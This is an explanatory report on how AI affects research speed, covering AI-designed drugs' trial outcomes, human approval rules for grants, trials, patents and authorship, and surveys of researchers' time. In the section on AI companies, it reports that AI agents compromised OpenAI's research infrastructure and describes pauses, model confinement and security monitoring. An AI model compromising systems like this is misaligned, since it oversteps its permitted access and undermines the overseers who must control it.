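AI-designed drugs have done well in phase I and about as well as other drugs in phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had passed phase I by the end of 2023, a rate of 88%, compared with 40–65% historically. In phase II the rate was about 40%, which matches the usual industry rate given by ProMarket but is higher than the 29% that BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes from the data company PitchBook.

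PitchBook counted only ten completed trials, far too few for a firm conclusion. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The phase I result is more certain, but the true rate could still be as low as 68%, barely above the historical range.

More recent figures show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase I, a substantially higher share than for the others. In phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI-enabled programmes had reached phase III to analyse. Roland argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through phase I, more of them should have failed in phase II. The argument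 is fair, but IQVIA's group of programmes is also small. Success rates across the industry did not change from the year before.

The usual explanation is that the two phases test different things. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, phase I mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests the biological idea that acting on the drug's target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing safe molecules that the body handles well, but not much better at choosing targets.

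The phase I results may be due to the choice of familiar biology and chemistry rather than to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI-derived programmes work in these familiar areas, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would match each AI-designed drug with a conventional one for an equally familiar target. Roland compares companies of similar size, which doesn't account for how familiar their targets are.

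Passing phase I doesn't guarantee that a drug goes further. The developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after phase I despite its favourable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994.

If 88% of drugs passed phase I instead of half and nothing else changed, programme-years per approval would fall from 75 to about 51. That gain would be larger than most tools bring and roughly equal to the gain from making discovery instantaneous. Each approved drug would still require the same number of phase II and phase III trials.

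The most advanced case is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug under FDA review. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with molecular simulation software from Schrödinger, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Takeda, which now owns the drug, has phase III results from nearly 3,000 patients. In a head-to-head trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an older drug for the same target. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026), attributes the gap to how selectively each drug acts on the target and how long each blocks an inflammatory signal. Both are properties of the molecule, and doctors already knew the target was a good one because deucravacitinib had been on the market since 2022.

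Rentosertib is a harder test, because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs gradually scar. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase IIa trial in China, in which 71 patients received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Respiratory Therapy reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

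This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is a short time in this disease. Other drugs have looked promising at this stage, including taladegib, which appeared to help in a 12-week trial with 41 patients (MIMS's *Hedgehog pathway inhibitor looks good for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025)). Ziritaxestat reached two 52-week phase III trials, but Maher and colleagues found that it did not slow the loss of lung capacity in either.

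A later analysis suggested that rentosertib had made patients biologically younger, according to TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026). A biological age score is a prediction about health, so it can't replace a longer trial that measures breathing.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in the phase III trial, which it calls the first phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. Drug Target Review reports that the company plans to enrol 320 patients in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Even if all 320 had started on the day of the announcement, the last measurements would not come in until September 2027.

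## Research steps that rules reserve for people

Before a trial such as Insilico's can treat anyone, an ethics committee has to approve the plan and a doctor has to take responsibility for the patients. The trial would need both even if AI wrote the whole plan. Both are forms of human sign-off, which is approval or responsibility that a rule or institution reserves for a person.

How much sign-off slows a project depends on what the person has to do before signing. If a ten-minute signature were the only human work left in a project that used to take 100 working days, the project could go up to 4,800 times faster under Amdahl's law. But if the project also has to wait 30 working days for a committee, it can go at most 4.3 times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly.

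### Grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, restricts the use of AI by both grant applicants and reviewers. For applications due from 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) does not consider an application to be the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. Applicants may use AI for "limited aspects" of the work. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, refuse to cover costs or end the grant.

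The same policy limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, not counting training and conference grants. NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The limit directly affects few people, as does arXiv's limit on papers.

At the University of California, San Francisco, investigators certify that the ideas in their application are their own and that AI did not substantially develop it, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. They do this by ticking a box, which takes seconds, though coming up with an original idea may have taken months. The NIH policy doesn't define "substantially", so a scientist who asks AI to reorganise a rough draft has to guess whether that is allowed.

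Judging the applications takes far longer. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the process. At least three experts write a critique of each application and score it from 1 to 9. The panel usually discusses the better-scoring half, and then every member gives a final score. NIH staff use the results to draw up a funding plan, and the heads of NIH's institutes make the awards.

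NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, and reviewers must sign an agreement to comply. NIH's stated reason is confidentiality, since nobody can guarantee where an AI tool will send or store an unpublished idea. It does not argue that AI reviews badly, so a model running on NIH's own computers would largely meet the objection. The US National Science Foundation already has a narrower rule. Its *Notice to Research Community* bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools that the agency has not approved.

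NIH is short of reviewing capacity. According to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), it had more than 35,000 applications under review in September 2026 for its January 2027 round. NIH expected the final number to be well above the record of 33,640, set in the May 2026 round. At three critiques per application, reviewers would have to write at least 105,000 critiques. If each took five hours, which is only a guess, the total would be about 260 years of full-time work for one person.

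To cope, most NIH panels now discuss 30–35% of applications instead of about half. With 35,000 applications, that means 10,500 to 12,250 discussions instead of 17,500. Applications in the middle third can still win funding, but only on the basis of their written critiques. NIH has therefore protected its timetable partly by reducing how much human judgement each application receives.

AI does not explain all of this. NIH first adopted these measures to clear a backlog from the government shutdown of late 2025, and it does not say why applications have reached a record. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the blogger DrugMonkey (2026), who has served on NIH panels, describes a "barrage" of good proposals that went unfunded in the 2025 financial year and were resubmitted. The overall success rate fell that year from about 20% to about 13%, largely because NIH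 began paying for several years of a grant at once. Rejected scientists apply again, so a shortage of money also creates more work for reviewers.

### Committees for patients and animals

A study of a new drug in people needs approval from an ethics committee. The FDA's regulations for these committees (21 CFR 56) require at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Unless the study qualifies for a faster procedure, a majority of members must attend the meeting, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. The committee must decide, among other things, whether the risks are reasonable in view of the likely benefits and whether patients will get a proper explanation before they consent. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review.

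Animal research funded by the US Public Health Service needs a similar committee, which must include a veterinarian. If no member asks for a full meeting, one qualified member can approve a protocol alone. The committee must also inspect the animal facilities every six months, and these inspections take the same time no matter how the researchers wrote their protocols.

Neither set of rules mentions AI. Researchers can use it to draft a protocol or consent form, and a committee's staff could use it to look for missing documents, but the committee's members still have to make the decision.

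Faster drafting can overwhelm such a committee. Suppose a committee can decide 20 protocols a month and used to receive 20, but researchers start using AI to write protocols and now submit 60. The queue grows by 40 a month. After six months it holds 240 protocols, and a new one will wait a year. After twelve months the wait is two years. Protocols wait just as long however quickly they were written, and the committee still approves at most 20 studies a month.

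Delays begin well before a committee reaches capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where protocols arrive at random and vary in how long they take to review, a committee that can handle 20 a month and receives 15 decides each one an average of six days after it arrives. If it receives 19, the average is a month. Real committees meet on fixed dates, which makes the delays longer.

The committee could hire enough people to triple its capacity, but experienced members are hard to find and most have other jobs. It could limit submissions, as NIH does, or spend a third as long on each protocol. A better solution is to sort protocols by risk. FDA regulations let one experienced member approve certain minimal-risk studies. If 45 of the 60 monthly protocols qualified, the full committee would have only 15 to consider, and the risky studies would get as much attention as before. An experienced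 member would still have to review each of the other 45, and if AI mainly produces more drug trials, few will qualify.

### Treating patients and releasing medicines

A company can start testing a new drug in people in the United States 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold (21 CFR 312). The same regulations make the investigator, usually a doctor, responsible for the patients' safety and for control of the drug throughout the trial. Investigators sign a form accepting these duties. They must supervise treatment personally or through someone who answers to them. They must also immediately report any serious medical problem a patient has and assess whether the drug could reasonably have caused it.

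The international standard for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), which regulators adopted in January 2025, allows investigators to delegate tasks but not their overall responsibility. Under the standard, a qualified doctor, or a dentist where appropriate, should be responsible for medical decisions in the trial. AI can fill in a report or flag an abnormal blood test, but a doctor has to decide whether the patient should keep taking the drug. The doctor's work grows with the number of patients, so designing the trial faster doesn't reduce it.

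In the EU, a Qualified Person must also certify that each batch of medicine, including medicines for trials, meets the legal requirements. A Qualified Person is a specialist with an approved scientific education and usually at least two years' experience in making or testing medicines. Under Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guide, other people can carry out the tests and review the records, but only a Qualified Person can certify the batch, and they must have good reason to trust the others' work.

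AI could save a lot of time in preparing this decision, for example by comparing hundreds of pages of production records with the approved process. But a draft annex on AI that the European Commission published in July 2025 would have kept generative AI out of critical manufacturing applications and required a qualified person to check its output in other uses. The certificate itself is not much of a bottleneck, as long as the Qualified Person can rely on the checks behind it.

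### Authors and inventors

AI can draft a paper but can't be its author under the rules most medical journals follow. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires authors to have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or critically revise the paper, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for all of it. It also requires them to disclose any use of AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) says AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

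Approving a paper takes a minute, but reading it carefully enough to take responsibility for it can take days. At three days per paper, a scientist whose agents write 50 papers a year would spend 150 working days checking them. Some papers may also have nobody who qualifies as an author. If AI chose the question, ran the analysis and wrote the text, a person who only read the finished paper may not have made the substantial contribution that the ICMJE requires. Researchers can avoid this requirement by posting their work without a journal, as OpenAI did with its mathematics.

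Patent law also requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to patent two inventions by listing an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, and in 2022 a US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only people can be inventors. The US patent office's current rules, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), require examiners to reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, so an AI system may generate ideas without becoming a co-inventor.

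A person has to conceive the invention. The courts define conception as having a specific, settled idea of the complete invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

This test is hard to apply to AI-assisted work. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a compound that blocks a certain protein, and it supplies one that works. The chemist's request stated only a goal, and the chemist got the specific idea by reading and understanding the system's answer. The guidance leaves open whether that counts as conception. However, it requires examiners to presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so most such patents will probably be granted, and any problem will arise later if a competitor challenges one in court.

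The guidance replaced a 2024 version that applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI. The patent office now uses that test only when several people were involved. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents, although the law has not changed.

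European practice is similar. In December 2021, a board of appeal at the European Patent Office rejected Thaler's applications (case J 8/20) because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. The office does not check whether the person named is the true inventor, and the board knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of an AI system from naming themselves as inventor. The requirement to name a person therefore hardly slows research in either place, but it can put a patent's validity at risk. Validity matters most in fields such as drug development, where companies rely on patents to recover the cost of trials.

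### Approval inside AI companies

AI companies also reserve some decisions for their staff, mostly under their own policies. Besides choosing what to scale up, people at OpenAI decide whether to pause or deploy a system. They paused some training in July 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

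The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply in July, but it fell much less after a second restriction in August. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59%. The computing allocated to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%.

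Controls on one model therefore don't necessarily slow a company's research as much as they slow work on that model. The overall slowdown depends on how well other work substitutes for the work being held up. OpenAI heard from researchers who had found other uses for the computing power, but it has not measured how valuable those uses were, and its figures cover just one week. Some work had to wait, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

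OpenAI also has a much faster form of human sign-off. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Overworked staff would therefore hold up research, whereas an overworked FDA would let a US drug trial go ahead, because the company may start if the agency has not objected after 30 days.

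Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" for all companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, notes that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

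Such a wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the older model. Suppose building the next model would take 100 days with the older model, and the new model makes the work either two or ten times as fast.

| Wait before using the new model | Days to build the next model if the new one doubles the pace | Days if it raises the pace tenfold |
|---|---|---|
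| None | 50 | 10 |
| 14 days | 57 | 23 |
| 60 days | 80 | 64 |
| 90 days | 95 | 91 |

A 14-day wait barely matters if the new model is only moderately better, but more than doubles the time if it is vastly better. A 90-day wait removes nearly all of the speed-up in both cases. The rule would therefore have the greatest effect when AI rapidly improves itself, which is the situation that worries Amodei most.

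In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once rapid self-improvement began. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six 90-day waits would total about a year and a half. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that slowing down for safety has competitive disadvantages.

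A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge the model, and it achieves little if nobody uses the time to test it. Amodei also proposes mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or further training. Those steps would then need human approval, and the speed of approval would depend on the number of qualified testers.

### Which approvals could be faster

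Someone has to answer for research that can hurt people. A doctor who neglects a trial patient can lose a medical licence, and a scientist who fabricates data can lose a grant, but nobody can impose either penalty on an AI system. Consent is another reason for the rules, because patients who join a trial can't check the toxicology themselves and rely on a committee that does not stand to gain from the study. OpenAI's experience in July also shows why people might want to keep the power to stop a system whose behaviour they have misjudged.

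These arguments support requiring human judgement more than requiring a signature. If a Qualified Person certified batches without looking at the evidence, someone could be blamed for a bad batch, but patients would be no safer. AI makes signing without reading more likely, because it produces more documents to sign without giving anyone more time to read them.

The arguments also don't justify all of the waiting. In March 2020, RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, went from the first draft of its protocol to its first patient in nine days, including approval by an ethics committee and the medicines regulator. People still made the decisions, but they made them quickly. However, RECOVERY began in an emergency, with drugs whose risks doctors already understood, and committees can't give every trial the same priority.

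For ordinary trials, the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation sets time limits that add up to about 60 days if the authorities have no questions, and about a month more if they do. In the US, *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the medical school association AAMC, found that NIH took longer to turn applications into awards over the past two years. It describes policy changes and the government shutdown rather than a need for more careful review. NIH's staff also fell by more than 4,000 in about a year, to roughly 17,000, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026).

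Some of this delay should be avoidable without taking any decision away from people. AI could check that an application is complete before it reaches a committee, so applicants don't wait a month to learn that a form is missing. *Academy Update* (2026), the Academy's newsletter for radiology researchers, reports that NIH is accepting suggestions until 8 December 2026 for reducing administrative work.

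The benefit of faster approval depends on how long the rest of the project takes. If a drug takes 14.5 years from target to approval, saving three months of paperwork shortens that by less than 2%. But suppose a study of existing medical records takes ten weeks of work and six weeks of waiting for ethics approval. Before AI, halving the wait would have cut the total from 16 weeks to 13. If AI reduces the work to one week, halving the wait cuts the total from seven weeks to four.

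## How researchers' time shifts when AI takes over tasks

When AI takes over part of a researcher's job, the freed hours should go to the tasks that AI can't do. In Jones's formula, the gain in research output depends heavily on whether they do. When AI does half the tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited AI can raise output fourfold if researchers move their freed time to the remaining half, but only twofold if they spend no more time on it than before.

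The prediction is hard to test, because few researchers record their hours by task and shares of time can be misleading. Suppose an economist works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them on code, and AI cuts the coding to two hours of instructing it and checking its work.

| What the economist does with the freed time | Hours on code | Hours on everything else | Everything else as a share of work |
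|---|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Spends it on other research tasks | 2 | 38 | 95% |
| Goes home early | 2 | 30 | 94% |
| Gets AI to write five times as much code | 10 | 30 | 75% |

A survey that measured only shares of time could hardly distinguish the second row from the third, although only one of them involves more research. In the last row, a timesheet would show no change, and the extra code is worth little if the other tasks were the bottleneck.

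### What scientists say they do with the time

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and said they mostly put this time back into research. Seven hours is about 15% of a 45-hour week. If the scientists can now do their old work in 38 hours and spend the other seven on more of the same, their output rises by about 18%.

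"More research" could mean almost anything, so the answer suggests that few scientists stop work early but doesn't show which tasks got the time. The survey's question about untested hypotheses is more informative. Nearly half of the scientists said their backlog was growing, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. They also reported substantial demand for ways to verify output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving to later stages of research. This fits the study's finding that AI is not helping as much in the laboratory, which Hall (2026) describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* for *Scientific American*.

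A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while it tests more of them. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten testable hypotheses a year and test eight, and with AI it thinks of 20 and tests 12. It now tests 50% more, but its backlog grows by eight a year instead of two. A laboratory that moved all its freed time to testing, the bottleneck, would test more hypotheses than this one and think of fewer. The growing backlog therefore suggests that some of the freed time goes into generating more hypotheses, which AI has already made easier.

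AI can produce hypotheses quickly. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes the case of the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, and within two days it returned five possible explanations. The one it ranked first matched the team's unpublished result. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that starts from such a list still has to do experiments, possibly for all five explanations.

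The survey has no comparison group, and the seven hours are an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. People may count work that they would never have done by hand. METR (2026) tried to avoid this in a survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, by asking how much more value they create with AI as well as how much faster they work. In one of its examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken eight hours by hand. That is a large speedup, but if the researcher would otherwise have managed with a simple chart, AI has freed no time and has used up ten minutes.

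### What scientists ask AI to do

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed usage logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The logs covered over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate. For specific research questions, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

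The logs also contain some of the new work that AI creates. After about a third of their requests, scientists followed up on the output to clarify, check or revise it, and they did so more often when the request required more expertise. The logs probably understate how much checking scientists do, since they don't record when a scientist looks up a citation in the library or reruns an analysis outside the chat.

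Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's summary, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performs well rather than on the problems they consider hardest. This fits the prediction that AI takes over the easier work, but doesn't show whether scientists then spend more time on the hard problems. They could be doing so, or they could be neglecting those problems because the easy work has become so quick. Chat logs can't distinguish the two because they don't record what scientists do outside the chat.

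### Inside two AI companies

AI companies keep better records than most universities, and their staff are keener users of AI. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 people, and logs from its coding agent. Staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. For most types of task, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including useful small tools and minor repairs that nobody had had time for.

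So the staff seem to have used much of the gain to do more of the same kinds of tasks, as in the last row of the economist's table. They also spent some time on supervision. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and some spent longer than before cleaning up code. One thought over 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. These are opinions about models from the summer of 2025, from people whose employer sells the product, and the delegation figures are surely out of date.

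OpenAI's records are newer but contain much more about the agents than about the people. Agent-workdays rose from 3.1 per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 per researcher by October, The Rundown AI reports, and at the busiest point of a typical day, more than two in three researchers had four or more agents working in parallel. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000, according to OpenAI and EconoTimes.

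At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and it cautions that the increase may reflect more expensive models and changes in how they behave as well as greater activity. Average running time nearly doubled while median spending quadrupled. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, but a good part of the rise in spending probably came from a higher cost per hour.

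The agents' total running time limits how closely a researcher can supervise them. A researcher with 5.7 agent-workdays a day has about 46 agent-hours to supervise. Spending five minutes on each would take nearly four hours, and ten minutes would fill the whole workday. Researchers must therefore be giving each agent-hour very little attention, or doing little else.

The amount of text AI generates has grown even faster than its running time. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of this text is code and intermediate steps that people may never need to see, and nobody reads 50 times as much as they did seven months earlier, so the volume of AI output doesn't show how long people spend on it.

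Between late January and early August, agent output grew most in research and infrastructure code, by 198,200 tokens per researcher per day, and in technical help and review, by 158,800, according to The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026). The article concludes that humans still make the strategic decisions, though token counts are poor evidence of that.

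The November report's section "Where researchers allocate their time" seems to cover areas of research rather than tasks. OpenAI classified people's contributions and found that those to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September. EconoTimes reports that the company links this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The increase could have happened without any change in how much of the day a safety researcher spends on coding, planning or reading results.

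The clearest example of freed time at OpenAI is a small one. The team that stopped holding office hours for failed experiments, a task AI took over, did so to work on other improvements to the company's systems. This is much the kind of shift the formula assumes. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, which suggests that researchers used some of their time to run more experiments. However, OpenAI also had more computing power, which would probably have led to more experiments even if researchers had not changed how they spent their time.

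OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to staff, a team that was indifferent between losing its agents and losing 40% of its staff would be about 1.7 times as productive per person with agents (1/0.6). The answer probably implies a smaller gain than this, because a smaller team would have more computing power per person. The question was also hypothetical.

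### When developers misjudged their own speed

Controlled trials can check people's impressions of how much time AI saves them. The best-known one is Becker, Rush and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial with 16 developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

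METR also watched screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing. Supervision and waiting took more time than AI saved.

The trial is out of date as a measurement of AI. It tested a few experts on code they knew extremely well, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old. The gap of 39 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured effect may have outlasted the slowdown, since better models don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. Codreanu's scientists report saving only about 15% of a working week, so an error half as large as the developers' could account for all of it.

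METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described its problems in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now appeared to finish tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers didn't want to join a trial that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

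A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has two tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts one to 54 minutes and the other to 20, a total saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first task because doing the second by hand would be annoying, the trial records a saving of 10%. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

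Even a perfect trial of this kind would only partly test the prediction, because it measures how long a task takes and not how developers spend the rest of their time. Johnston and colleagues cite one field experiment that did look at the wider pattern of work. Employees given an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones.

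### From more code to longer reviews

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review.

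The number of completed work items rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that individual items had become larger, which would have hidden some of the gain. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

This looks like a typical bottleneck, but we would expect only a small gain in finished work even without problems at the review stage. If we assume that writing code takes a third of the time needed to complete a work item, making it 30% faster speeds up the whole by about 8% under Amdahl's law. Chen and Stratton's data could easily miss an effect of that size. The longer and more frequent revisions are better evidence that AI has created work at later stages.

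It is less clear that people have shifted their time to review. A review can take longer because the reviewer spends more hours on it or because the code waits while everyone writes more code. Only the extra hours would be the shift that the formula predicts. Software engineering is also an imperfect stand-in for research, and most of the data predate the strongest models of 2026.

Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a similar case in research, in which a researcher had an AI agent update an old paper with new data. The agent ran the analyses and drafted the new paper with little prompting. A graduate student then audited the work by hand and found that the agent had missed some data and miscoded some of the rest. The researcher concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone with doctoral-level expertise. Nobody would have updated the paper without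 AI, so the student's hours on the audit added to human work.

Self-reports, logs and trials are most consistent in showing that some time goes into correcting or checking AI. This was true of Anthropic's staff, the developers on METR's recordings and the scientists in Liao and colleagues' logs. The evidence conflicts on how much time is left over. People usually report large savings, but developers lost time in the first METR trial, and Chen and Stratton found no clear gain in finished work. Part of the difference comes from older tools and from surveys that cover the tasks people chose to give to AI. People also tend to remember the attempts that worked. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring AI's contribution to AI research, warns that reports of such contributions are biased towards successes.

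A convincing test would randomly assign better AI to some research groups and ask people in every group, at random moments, what they were working on. It would have to run for months because people need time to rearrange their work. By then, the models would have changed.

### The disowned study of a materials laboratory

A late 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, appeared to have done something close to this. It described an AI tool that a large company had supposedly introduced in stages among more than 1,000 materials scientists. It reported that AI took over much of the work of inventing materials and that the scientists moved to judging its suggestions, which the best of them did much better than the rest. No other study had such a direct measurement of how researchers' time shifted, and people cited the paper widely. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden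 age of discovery* (2024), for example, links to it.

In May 2025, MIT said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and it asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper therefore provides no evidence that scientists move from inventing to judging, and neither does any later estimate that relies on its numbers. Its conclusion could still be true, and parts of it resemble what Anthropic's staff said about reviewing code. But the resemblance doesn't make the data more credible, since a paper that so many people believed would likely seem plausible even if its data were unreliable.

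### More papers, on fewer topics

Publication records don't show how scientists spend their time, but they cover far more scientists than timesheets do. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues examined about 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They looked for signs of AI-written text, then compared scientists' output after those signs first appeared with the output of similar scientists whose papers showed none. The apparent AI users posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints in biology and the social sciences.

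The number of papers can rise by a third without the amount of research rising as much. Scientists may start using AI when they have several results to write up, and a statistical comparison can't fully remove that effect. Writing is also the part of the work that AI made easiest. If drafting took 20% of the time for each paper and AI made it instantaneous, scientists could write 25% more papers while spending the same number of hours on each experiment. They could get the rest of the increase by splitting their results into smaller papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality. Among papers with signs of AI use, more complex language was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal.

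In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. They counted all kinds of AI, including the machine learning methods that came before chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of that gap may exist because well-funded, productive groups are more likely to use AI, so it doesn't show that using AI triples a scientist's output.

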